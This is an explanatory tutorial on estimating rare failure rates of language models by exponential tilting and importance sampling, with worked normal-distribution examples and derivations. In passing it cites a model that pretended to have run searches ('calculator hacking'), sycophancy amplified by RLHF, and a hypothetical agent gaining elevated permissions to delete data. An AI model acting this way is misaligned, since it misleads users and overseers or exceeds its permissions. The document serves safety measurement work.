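# Exponential tilting for estimating the probability of rare failures in sampled models

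## Estimating how often a model's score crosses a threshold

Exponential tilting is a technique from probability theory for estimating the probability of rare events. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of a score, which makes high-scoring outcomes more common, and then weights the sampled outcomes to recover the event's original probability. Financial analysts and physicists who simulate molecules used such methods long before anyone applied them to machine-learning models. For a model, the rare event is usually a failure, such as a harmful answer from a chatbot that nearly always refuses.

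A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a random draw settles which token comes next. The same prompt therefore yields different outputs on different runs. Call the distribution of these outputs, as sampled in ordinary use, the base distribution P. A score S attaches a number to each sample, and a sample counts as a failure when its score reaches a threshold a. The failure event F is the set of samples with S ≥ a, and the aim is to estimate its probability under P:

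p = P(S ≥ a)

The score can be anything a program can compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an automated judge grade each answer for harmfulness on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and counted 0.75 or more as a failure. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a small model that writes children's stories and scored each story for reading difficulty.

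Real scores have no known distribution, so an artificial case with an exact answer is useful. Suppose S is normally distributed under P with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failure begins at a = 5. Then p is about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in roughly 3.5 million samples.

### Why very small probabilities matter

The expected number of failures is the number of queries times p (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly active users. If each sent only one message a week, a failure with the probability in the normal example would happen about 287 times a week.

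Testing before release can miss very rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's current method, which takes recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the last response, generates a new one with the model awaiting release, and counts the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in these experiments, the method was limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards failures and then correcting for the skew, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

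### The error of plain sampling

Plain Monte Carlo draws N independent samples from P and reports the fraction that fail. Write 1_F(x) for the indicator of failure, which is 1 if sample x lies in F and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of its square is also p, so its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent samples divides the variance by N. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p:

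√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

The approximation holds when p is small. Np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so the precision depends only on how many failures turn up. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. The method needs about 1/(pε²) samples for a relative error of ε, or about 350 million for a 10% error in the normal example.

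With far fewer samples, the estimate is nearly useless. A million samples from the normal example contain no failures about 75% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. A single failure makes it 10⁻⁶, about 3.5 times too high, and no value between zero and 10⁻⁶ is possible. The chance of seeing no failures in N samples is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, so a million samples without a failure still support an upper bound of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the true value.

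Williams and colleagues did the same kind of calculation when they asked how common a new type of misbehaviour could be without their audit finding it. They assumed that the audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled messages, allowed for up to ten new types, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. This gave a threshold rate of 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, or an average of 20 cases in the sample. The failure in the normal example is a hundred times rarer than this threshold.

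### Sampling from another distribution

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution Q, the proposal, under which failures are more common. Each sample then receives an importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), its probability under P divided by its probability under the proposal. To see why this works, write p as a sum over all possible samples, then multiply and divide by Q(x):

p = Σ P(x) 1_F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · 1_F(x) = mean of w(x) 1_F(x) under Q

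For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. The estimate is the average of w(x) 1_F(x) over N samples from Q. Each term has mean p, so the estimate is unbiased for every N.

Because the estimate divides by Q(x), Q must give positive probability to every failure that has positive probability under P (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Angell and colleagues require the stronger condition that Q cover every output P can produce. That is sufficient but not necessary, because harmless samples contribute zero to the estimate whatever their weight.

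A model with only three possible outputs shows what the condition prevents and how inaccurate an estimate can still be when the condition holds. Under P, one output is harmless and has probability 0.999, and the other two are failures with probabilities 0.0009 and 0.0001, so p = 0.001. The table compares five proposals. Its last column gives the relative variance, which is the variance of one weighted sample divided by p². Dividing the relative variance by N gives the squared relative error.

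| Proposal | Harmless output | Commoner failure | Rarer failure | Mean of the estimate | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 999 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 2.28 |
| Lopsided | 0.5 | 0.499999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | about 10,000 |
| Rarer failure left out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.81 |
| P conditioned on F | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 |

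The balanced proposal reaches 10% error with 228 samples, where plain sampling needs about 100,000. The lopsided proposal produces failures just as often but does ten times worse than plain sampling, because its rarer failure has a weight of 100 and is drawn only about once in a million samples. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives part of the failure event far too little probability, so the weights there are huge. Leaving out the rarer failure breaks the support condition. The estimate then converges to 0.0009 with lower variance than under the balanced proposal, so the samples give no sign that a tenth of the failure probability is missing.

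A formula from Yang and colleagues accounts for the rows that satisfy the condition. Let r be the probability of failure under the proposal, and let C measure how unevenly the proposal treats different failures: the mean, over failures drawn from Q, of (P(x|F)/Q(x|F) − 1)². Here P(x|F) is the probability of x given that a failure has occurred. Then

relative variance = (1 − r + C)/r

If Q = P, then r = p and C = 0, which gives the plain Monte Carlo value (1 − p)/p. For the balanced proposal, r = 0.5 and C = 0.64. A good proposal therefore has to make failures frequent and keep their relative frequencies close to those under P.

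### The ideal proposal

Both requirements hold perfectly for one distribution, P conditioned on F:

Q*(x) = P(x) 1_F(x) / p

Every sample from Q* is a failure with weight P(x)/Q*(x) = p, which is the right answer, so the variance is zero and one sample would be enough. In the normal example, Q* is the part of the bell curve at or above 5, scaled up by a factor of about 3.5 million. Its mean is only 5.19 because scores just above 5 are by far the most common failures.

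We cannot use Q* directly because its density contains p, the probability we are trying to estimate, so we would need to know p to compute the weight of even one sample. We can draw from Q* without knowing p by sampling from P and discarding everything outside F, but in the normal example each draw takes 3.5 million samples on average, and the weights remain unknown.

Building the ideal proposal token by token is also impractical. It requires multiplying the probability of each next token by the chance that the text ends in failure if that token comes next, and then rescaling. Yang and colleagues point out that this chance is a sum over all possible continuations. GPT-2 Small, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of length ten. Before the first token, the chance of eventual failure is p itself, the quantity being estimated. Practical methods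 therefore approximate Q*. Exponential tilting gives an approximation whose shape depends only on the score and one adjustable strength.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Choosing an approximation calls for some measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the mean log-ratio of two distributions over samples from the first:

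KL(Q∥P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of log(Q/P) over samples from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A sample contributes one nat to the average when it is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable under Q as under P.

Suppose the only outcomes are failure and success, and failure has probability 0.01 under P and 0.5 under Q. Then KL(Q∥P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61 nats. In the other direction, KL(P∥Q) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. The order matters because KL is an average over samples from the first distribution.

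The ideal proposal Q* multiplies the probability of every failure by 1/p, so KL(Q*∥P) = ln(1/p), or about 15.1 nats in the normal example. Any distribution that produces only failures must diverge from P by at least this much.

A proposal with a small divergence from the ideal one can still give a poor estimate. Within the failure event, the lopsided proposal in the table above is only about 0.11 nats from the ideal one when the divergence is averaged over the proposal's own samples, but its relative variance is 10,000. The divergence is small because those samples almost never include the neglected failure.

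### What varies from one sample to the next

"The probability of failure" means little until we specify what is random. The source of randomness may be the prompt, the model's output, or the model's environment (the search results, files and tool responses it receives).

Some work on rare failures draws prompts at random and takes the model's most probable next token, so that only the input varies. Yang and colleagues, like Angell and colleagues, hold the prompt fixed and let the output vary. The two approaches can give very different failure rates. A failure rate of one in ten thousand, averaged over prompts, might mean that every prompt fails that often, or that one prompt in ten thousand fails every time. Sampling repeatedly from an ordinary prompt would eventually produce a failure in the first case but never in the second. A proposal built for one source of randomness also does not search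 the other.

The environment is the hardest of these to reproduce. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" (using a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search) in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. They trace most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real environment, and estimate that with a perfect environment their largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Importance sampling cannot correct this mismatch, because its weights only recover probabilities under P. If P is a simulation that differs from deployment, more samples make the estimate more precise but do not remove the error caused by that difference.

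### The score that defines failure and the score that guides the search

In the normal example, the same score defines failure and shows which samples come close to it, but these can be two separate scores. Dorman and colleagues distinguish a "target observable", which captures the property under study, from a "biasing observable", which steers the sampling and may be a stand-in that needs less computation when the target needs a lot. In their own experiments, they use one score for both.

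Failure must be defined before p is estimated, because p depends on the definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports results under three nested definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds any other answer that is not a refusal, and the third adds gibberish. For the same model and prompts, widening F cannot lower p.

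A proxy score, which guides the search without defining the failure, can be chosen more freely. It affects the choice of proposal, but the indicator 1_F still determines which samples count, so a poor proxy increases the estimate's variance but leaves it unbiased as long as the support condition holds. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. This failure either happens or doesn't, with no natural measure of progress towards it. A proxy could reward the delete command alone. Many of the resulting samples would lack the permissions and contribute nothing to the estimate, which wastes computation but does little other harm. A proxy that favours only one way of deleting the data is more dangerous, because it can cause the other ways to be sampled too rarely.

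Proxies can also guide a search without a proposal distribution. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and use its internal activations to decide which half-finished outputs should get more of the sampling budget.

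## How tilting makes high scores common

For a score S and a tilt strength β, the tilted distribution P_β is

P_β(x) = P(x) exp(βS(x)) / M(β), where M(β) = Σ P(x) exp(βS(x))

Setting β = 0 leaves P unchanged, and a larger β favours high scores more strongly. Dividing by the normalising constant M(β), the mean of exp(βS) under P, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using the log normaliser ψ(β) = ln M(β), we can also write P_β(x) = P(x) exp(βS(x) − ψ(β)).

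The constant cancels when we compare two samples. If one scores a point higher than the other, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β. If they have the same score, the ratio does not change. The tilt never reduces a positive probability to zero, as *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) also notes, so P_β always meets the support condition for importance sampling.

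Tilting comes from insurance mathematics. Esscher used a version of it in 1932 to study an insurer's risk, and Cramér, in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, English translation 2018), applied it to sums of many independent quantities, such as insurance claims. The central limit theorem gives a normal approximation to such a sum, but its relative error can be large far from the mean, where totals are large enough to ruin an insurer. Cramér tilted the distribution of a single claim until the large total became the average one, used the normal approximation there, and converted the answer back to the original distribution. Siegmund, in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests* (1976), simulated samples from tilted distributions to estimate how often a running total leaves a band through its upper edge, and worked out which tilt is best as that edge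 moves farther away.

### Why the mean score rises

The derivatives of ψ describe what the tilt does to the score. Differentiating M(β) brings down a factor of S(x) from the exponent:

ψ′(β) = M′(β)/M(β) = Σ S(x) P(x) exp(βS(x)) / M(β) = Σ S(x) P_β(x)

The last sum is the mean score under P_β. Differentiating again gives

ψ″(β) = M″(β)/M(β) − (M′(β)/M(β))²

which is the mean of S² under P_β minus the square of the mean of S, or the variance of the score. Both steps are valid for any β strictly inside the range where M(β) is finite. A variance is positive unless every sample has the same score, so the mean score rises with β throughout that range. It rises fastest where the tilted scores are most spread out.

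Increasing β moves the whole score distribution up, whereas a higher mean alone would not guarantee more samples above a threshold. For any level t, the derivative of P_β(S ≥ t) with respect to β is the covariance, under P_β, between S and the indicator of S ≥ t. The indicator never decreases as S increases, so the covariance cannot be negative. Increasing β therefore never makes failures rarer when the same score is used for the tilt and to define failure.

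### The normal example

In the normal example, the density of S under P is proportional to exp(−s²/2), and the tilt multiplies this by exp(βs). Completing the square, as Ramos does in *Exponential Tilting, Concentration, and Convex Duality*, gives

−s²/2 + βs = −(s − β)²/2 + β²/2

The first term on the right is the exponent of a normal density with mean β and standard deviation 1. The second term does not depend on s, so it goes into the normaliser, giving ψ(β) = β²/2. Tilting a normal score therefore shifts the bell curve to the right without changing its shape. The derivatives of ψ agree with this, since ψ′(β) = β is the new mean and ψ″(β) = 1 is the unchanged variance.

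| Tilt strength β | Mean score | Probability of failure (S ≥ 5) | Samples per failure, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million |
| 1 | 1 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00135 | 741 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0228 | 44 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.159 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.841 | 1.2 |

At β = 5 the curve is centred on the threshold, so half of all samples fail. These failures are more extreme than those of the ideal proposal Q*, with a mean score of 5.80 instead of 5.19, because the tilt also favours higher scores among failures. The importance weights correct for this. Ramos tried the harder case of estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10. None of ten million plain samples exceeded 10. A million samples from the tilt with β = 10 gave an estimate of 7.67 × 10⁻²⁴, against a true value of 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴.

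### When the tilt makes failures more common

If a proxy score guides the tilt, high scores still become common, but failures may not. For any event, Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions*, write the tilted probability as a ratio of two means under P. The numerator is the mean of exp(βS) counting only samples in the event, and the denominator is the mean over all samples. To apply this to failure, let M_F(β) be the average of exp(βS) over failures and M_N(β) its average over non-failures, both under P. Failures make up a fraction p of the samples, so

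P_β(F) = p M_F(β) / (p M_F(β) + (1 − p) M_N(β))

Dividing this by the probability of no failure gives the odds:

P_β(F) / (1 − P_β(F)) = [p/(1 − p)] · [M_F(β)/M_N(β)]

The tilt multiplies the odds of failure by M_F/M_N, so failures become more common exactly when exp(βS) has a higher average over failures than over non-failures. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, which uses a tilted diffusion model to look for failures in simulated vehicles. In the normal example with β = 5, the ratio is about 3.5 million, which raises the odds of failure from one in 3.5 million to even.

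In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) reached the same condition by asking when training on human ratings makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised form, this training produces the original model tilted by the learned reward S, so agreement increases when exp(βS) has a higher average over agreeing answers than over correcting ones.

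For small β, exp(βS) is close to 1 + βS, and the condition only requires failures to have a higher mean score than non-failures. For large β, a few extreme scores can dominate the averages, and Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which this reverses the effect of the tilt. Suppose, for example, that every failure scores 1, while non-failures score 0 except for one in a thousand that scores 3. The mean score is 1 for failures and 0.003 for non-failures. At β = 2, the tilt multiplies the odds of failure by about 5.3. At β = 3, the factor is 2.2. It reaches 1 at β ≈ 3.44, where the rare non-failures scoring 3 have gained enough weight to cancel the failures' advantage. At β = 4, it is 0.33, so failures are rarer than under P.

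### Conditions that guarantee more failures

For β ≥ 0, the tilt cannot make failures rarer if their scores stochastically dominate those of non-failures, meaning that for every level t, a failure is at least as likely as a non-failure to score t or more. Any non-decreasing function of the score then has an average at least as high over failures as over non-failures. Because exp(βs) is non-decreasing in s when β ≥ 0, M_F(β) ≥ M_N(β). For β > 0, the tilt makes failures strictly more common unless the two groups have identical score distributions. Khandait and colleagues state the theorem for every β at which the tilt exists, but it does not hold for negative β, where exp(βs) decreases with s.

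Dominance concerns only the ordering of scores, and the two groups may overlap heavily. If failures have normal scores with mean 1 and non-failures have normal scores with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1, then M_F/M_N equals e^β. The odds of failure therefore grow without limit as β increases, even though many non-failures outscore many failures. Tilting can also help without dominance, as it does for β below 3.44 in the example with the rare scores of 3.

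A stronger condition gives a numerical bound. Suppose the lowest failure score exceeds the highest non-failure score by at least a margin m > 0:

inf over F of S ≥ sup outside F of S + m

(The infimum and supremum are the lowest and highest values, or the limits that the scores approach.) Write b for the supremum over non-failures. Then M_F(β) is at least exp(β(b + m)) and M_N(β) is at most exp(βb), so the tilt multiplies the odds of failure by at least exp(βm). For β ≥ 0 this gives

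P_β(F) ≥ 1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p] exp(−βm))

If the tilt exists for every β ≥ 0, the failure probability under the tilted distribution tends to 1 as β grows. With p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ and a margin of 1, β = 15.1 is enough to make at least half the samples fail.

Two printed statements in Khandait and colleagues' paper need correcting. Assumption 1 is meant to state that the score goes up with failure, but its inequality is backwards and puts the highest non-failure score above the highest failure score. Corollary 1 uses the infimum over non-failures where the proof needs the supremum, so it only requires failures to outscore the lowest-scoring non-failures. This condition is too weak because it holds even if failures score 1 and non-failures score either 0 or 2, in which case a strong tilt moves nearly all the probability to the non-failures that score 2.

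The normal example has no margin (m = 0), because non-failures can score arbitrarily close to 5. The bound therefore guarantees only that P_β(F) is at least p, even though P_β(F) rises to 0.5 at β = 5 and tends to 1 as β increases further.

### Using failure itself as the score

The simplest score with a margin is the failure indicator, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then M_F(β) = e^β and M_N(β) = 1, so

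P_β(F) = pe^β / (1 − p + pe^β)

This is the margin bound with m = 1, holding as an equality. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies the same formula for language models trained on a pass-or-fail reward, and inverts it to find the tilt that reaches a target rate r:

β = ln(r/(1 − r)) + ln((1 − p)/p)

A 90% rate requires β ≈ 4.4 when p = 0.1 and β ≈ 17.3 when p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Choosing β this way needs at least a rough estimate of p.

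In theory this is an excellent proposal. All failures have the same score, so tilting preserves their relative frequencies under P at every β. The unevenness term C in the variance formula from the previous section is therefore zero. As β grows, the tilted distribution approaches the ideal proposal Q*.

Drawing samples from a distribution tilted by a failure indicator, which scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, is difficult. While every sample scores 0, a search that compares scores or follows their slope does no better than plain sampling. A graded score guides the search before it finds a failure. With the normal score and β = 5, the tilt multiplies the probability of a sample scoring 3 by about 148 relative to one scoring 2, although neither is a failure. Khandait and colleagues therefore replace the indicator with a smoother score, though even theirs gave little guidance in some tests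 where many different inputs received the same value.

### Where tilting breaks down

The tilt exists only if M(β) is finite, which holds on an interval that contains 0 but may not include every positive β. For example, a score with an exponential distribution of rate θ has density θ exp(−θs) for s ≥ 0. Multiplying by exp(βs) and normalizing gives an exponential distribution with rate θ − β and mean 1/(θ − β), so the tilt exists only for β < θ. This limit matters little here, because the mean can be made as large as needed while β stays below θ. Ramos works through the case θ = 1 with a threshold of 20. A tilt of β = 0.95 raises the mean to 20, and about 37% of the samples then exceed the threshold.

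For other scores, tilting can raise the mean only up to a limit. If the density is proportional to exp(−s)/s³ for s ≥ 1, the tilt exists up to β = 1, where the density becomes 2/s³. Its mean is 2, which is the largest mean any tilt can reach. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, avoid this situation by considering only thresholds below the mean at the upper end of the interval of allowed β.

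If the score S has a heavy upper tail, weighting by exp(βS) cannot produce an upward tilt. For example, if the probability of exceeding s falls like 1/s², exp(βs) grows faster than that probability shrinks for every β > 0, so M(β) is infinite. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* notes that a non-negative heavy-tailed variable still permits negative β, but this only makes low scores more common. A finite sample cannot directly reveal that M(β) is infinite, because the sample average of exp(βS) is always finite. One remedy is to tilt by a different function of the score. In this example, ln S has an exponential tail of rate 2, so tilting by ln S works for β < 2. The failure event stays the same, since S ≥ a is equivalent to ln S ≥ ln a.

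If scores have an upper limit, such as a judge's grade between 0 and 1, the tilt exists at every strength, as Dymetman notes. Ramos shows that the variance of a bounded score is at most a quarter of its range squared, whatever the tilt, so the mean of a grade between 0 and 1 rises by at most 0.25 for each unit of β. The mean also levels off near the top. For a score that is equally likely to be −1 or +1 under P, the tilted mean is tanh β, which is 0.76 at β = 1, 0.96 at β = 2 and 0.995 at β = 3. This levelling off matters most when failures and non-failures share the highest score. A strong tilt then approaches P restricted to the top-scoring samples, and if only one in fifty of those is a failure, the failure probability approaches 2% as β grows.

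A proxy can also give failures low scores. For example, a proxy that counts insults would score rude answers above dangerous instructions written politely. If these instructions are the failure, M_F is smaller than M_N and tilting makes failures rarer in the samples. The estimate may then need more samples than plain Monte Carlo would.

Tilting can make failures more common overall without making every kind more common. In the three-output model from the previous section, the harmless output has probability 0.999 and the two failures have probabilities 0.0009 and 0.0001. If the more common failure scores 7 and the other two outputs score 0, tilting with β = 1 raises the total failure probability from 0.1% to about 50% but halves the probability of the rarer failure. The relative variance is about 199, only five times better than the 999 of plain sampling. If both failures scored 7, the relative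 variance would be 0.91.

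## Why the tilt gives the highest mean score for a given divergence

A proposal could favour high scores in other ways, for instance by discarding every sample below some level, or by weighting samples by a power of the score. What distinguishes exponential weighting is that no other distribution at the same KL divergence from P has as high a mean score. This follows from the Gibbs variational principle, which describes the log normaliser as the largest value of a trade-off between score and divergence. Writing E_Q[S] for the mean score under a distribution Q,

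ψ(β) = max over Q of (β E_Q[S] − KL(Q∥P))

The expression in brackets is β times the mean score under Q, minus the divergence of Q from P in nats. Only the tilted distribution P_β maximizes it.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) attributes the principle to Gibbs's work of 1902, and *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces rigorous versions to Kullback and Sanov. Many papers name it after Donsker and Varadhan, but *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) distinguishes it from their 1975 lemma. Gibbs's principle fixes the function and searches over distributions, whereas the lemma fixes two distributions and searches over functions to recover the divergence between them.

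### The proof

By the definition of the tilt, ln P_β(x) = ln P(x) + βS(x) − ψ(β). Subtracting this from ln Q(x) and averaging over samples from Q gives

KL(Q∥P_β) = KL(Q∥P) − βE_Q[S] + ψ(β)

and rearranging,

βE_Q[S] − KL(Q∥P) = ψ(β) − KL(Q∥P_β)

The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when Q = P_β, so the left side is at most ψ(β) and equals ψ(β) only when Q = P_β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives much of the theory of tilted distributions from a closely related identity and the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative.

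In the normal example, a normal distribution Q with mean μ and standard deviation 1 has divergence μ²/2 from P, so the left side becomes βμ − μ²/2. This is largest at μ = β, where it equals β²/2, the value of ψ(β) found earlier. Distributions of other shapes give smaller values. At β = 5 the maximum is 12.5, while the ideal proposal Q* (P conditioned on failure) has a mean score of 5.19 and a divergence of 15.07 nats, which gives 10.87. The difference of 1.63 is KL(Q*∥P₅).

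*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states the principle with a supremum, which the tilt attains if the tilted mean of |βS| is finite. This condition can fail only at an end of the range of allowed β. For example, if the density of the score is proportional to exp(−s)/s² for s ≥ 1, the tilted density at β = 1 is 1/s², which is a proper distribution with an infinite mean. Its divergence from P is also infinite, so the trade-off is undefined there. Other distributions bring the trade-off as close to ψ(1) as we like, but none reaches it.

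### A fixed divergence or a fixed mean

In practice we may have a limit on the divergence or a target for the mean score. Write m(β) for the mean score under P_β and K(β) for KL(P_β∥P). Putting Q = P_β into the identity gives K(β) = βm(β) − ψ(β), and subtracting the general case from this one gives

β(m(β) − E_Q[S]) = K(β) − KL(Q∥P) + KL(Q∥P_β)

If β > 0 and the KL divergence of Q from P is at most K(β), the right side is non-negative. Q therefore cannot have a higher mean score than P_β, and their mean scores are equal only if Q = P_β.

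Suppose instead that Q must have a mean score of at least m(β). The left side is then zero or negative, so KL(Q∥P) must be at least K(β), again with equality only for P_β. The tilt therefore has the least divergence of any distribution that meets the required mean score. Khandait and colleagues prove this second form with Lagrange multipliers. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) uses an identity equivalent to the one above.

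If Q has exactly the same mean score as P_β, the identity reduces to

KL(Q∥P) = KL(Q∥P_β) + KL(P_β∥P)

which resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths. The tilt with β = 5.19 has the same mean score as Q* but costs 13.45 nats instead of 15.07, and the remaining 1.61 nats (allowing for rounding) are the divergence of Q* from that tilt. For the budget form, compare two ways of spending 12.5 nats. Keeping only samples that score above about 4.48 gives a mean of 4.69, while the tilt gives a mean of 5.

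Both forms assume that some tilt has the required mean or uses the whole divergence budget. In the earlier example with density proportional to exp(−s)/s³, no tilt has a mean above 2. For a mean of 3, Yu's duality theorem still gives the lower limit on the divergence, which distributions can approach but not attain.

### How much score a nat buys

It is tempting to say that tilting gives the most score per nat, but this is true only at a fixed budget. A small increase in β raises the mean score at the rate ψ″(β), and it raises the divergence K(β) = βψ′(β) − ψ(β) at the rate βψ″(β). Dividing one by the other gives the marginal gain:

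dm/dK = 1/β

At β = 5, one more nat of divergence should therefore raise the mean score by about 0.2. In the normal example, increasing the divergence from 12.5 to 13.5 nats raises the mean from 5 to 5.196.

The average gain is the total rise in the mean divided by the total divergence. For a standard normal score, it is β/(β²/2) = 2/β, which is twice the marginal gain of 1/β.

| Tilt strength β | Rise in mean score | Divergence (nats) | Marginal gain per nat | Average gain per nat |
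|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average gain per nat grows without limit as β falls to 0. The same is true of any score that varies under P and has a finite M(β) on both sides of zero. If the score's variance is σ², a weak tilt raises the mean by about βσ² and diverges from P by about β²σ²/2 nats, so the average gain is again about 2/β. No tilt maximises it, and at β = 0 it is 0/0. A distribution that barely differs from P can easily have a higher average gain than P₅ and still be useless for finding failures.

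The principle also limits what any other method can achieve. A score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ψ(β) never exceeds its value for a normal score with the same mean and standard deviation σ. For such a score, the variational principle gives, for every β > 0,

E_Q[S] − E_P[S] ≤ KL(Q∥P)/β + βσ²/2

Minimizing the right side over β gives the bound √(2σ² KL(Q∥P)), which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) applies to models trained on a reward. Tilting a normally distributed score attains this bound exactly, so doubling the rise in its mean takes four times the divergence. A grade between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, because its variance under any tilt is at most 1/4, so raising its mean by 0.5 requires a divergence of at least half a nat, whatever the method.

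### A high mean score is not the same as many failures

Rare-event estimation needs failures, and a high mean score is only a means to that end. If we ask instead for the least divergence that gives F a chosen probability r, the answer is a different distribution. Split Q into its failures and its non-failures, and write Q_F and Q_N for Q conditioned on each, with P_F and P_N defined in the same way. Then

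KL(Q∥P) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + r KL(Q_F∥P_F) + (1 − r) KL(Q_N∥P_N)

The first two terms depend only on r. The last two are zero when Q keeps the relative frequencies that P has within each group. For a given r, the distribution with the smallest divergence from P therefore multiplies the probability of every failure by r/p and that of every non-failure by (1 − r)/(1 − p). For r = 1/2 in the normal example, its divergence is about 6.8 nats. The tilt with β = 5 also makes half the samples fail, but its divergence is 12.5 nats.

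| Distribution | Mean score | Probability of failure | Divergence from P (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.097 | 6.8 |
| All of F raised by one factor | 2.59 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Tilt, β = 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| P conditioned on F | 5.19 | 1 | 15.1 |

The first two rows have the same divergence. The tilt has the higher mean score, as the principle guarantees, but produces failures only about a fifth as often. The decomposition accounts for the extra 5.7 nats in the third row. About 4.6 nats come from the non-failures, whose average score the tilt raises from around 0 to 4.2. The other 1.1 come from the failures, which the tilt pushes further above the threshold than they would be under P.

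This is consistent with the variational principle, because multiplying the probability of every output in F by the same factor is the same as tilting by the failure indicator, whose mean is the probability of failure. Dymetman derives the same formula for the divergence this way. As r approaches 1, the divergence approaches that of the ideal proposal, which is ln(1/p), or about 15.1 nats.

These divergences also give an upper bound on p. The ideal proposal has a mean score of at least 5, and any distribution with a mean that high has a divergence of at least 12.5 nats. The ideal proposal's divergence is ln(1/p), so p is at most exp(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The true value is about 13 times smaller.

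The error of an importance-sampling estimate depends on the second moment of the weighted failures, not on the proposal's closeness to P. The tilt is a perfect proposal only for estimating a different quantity, M(β). A sample from P_β has weight M(β)exp(−βS), so multiplying the weight by exp(βS) gives M(β) every time. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) states this zero-variance property alongside the Gibbs principle and notes that the best proposal depends on the quantity being estimated.

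### Why use the score anyway

The main reason is that a graded score, unlike the failure indicator, can guide a search before it has found any failures. The 4.6 nats used on non-failures go toward samples that score 3 or 4. These samples don't help if only failures count, but a search that changes its samples gradually can use them to reach a score of 5.

The tilt also has a theoretical justification when the score is a sum of many independent terms, because conditioning on a rare total makes each term look tilted. Physicists call this the Gibbs conditioning principle. Suppose we roll a large number of fair dice and keep only the runs with an average of 4.5. In those runs, the distribution of a single die is close to a fair die's distribution tilted to have a mean of 4.5. The tilt's strength is about 0.37, so a six comes up about 35% of the time and a one about 5%.

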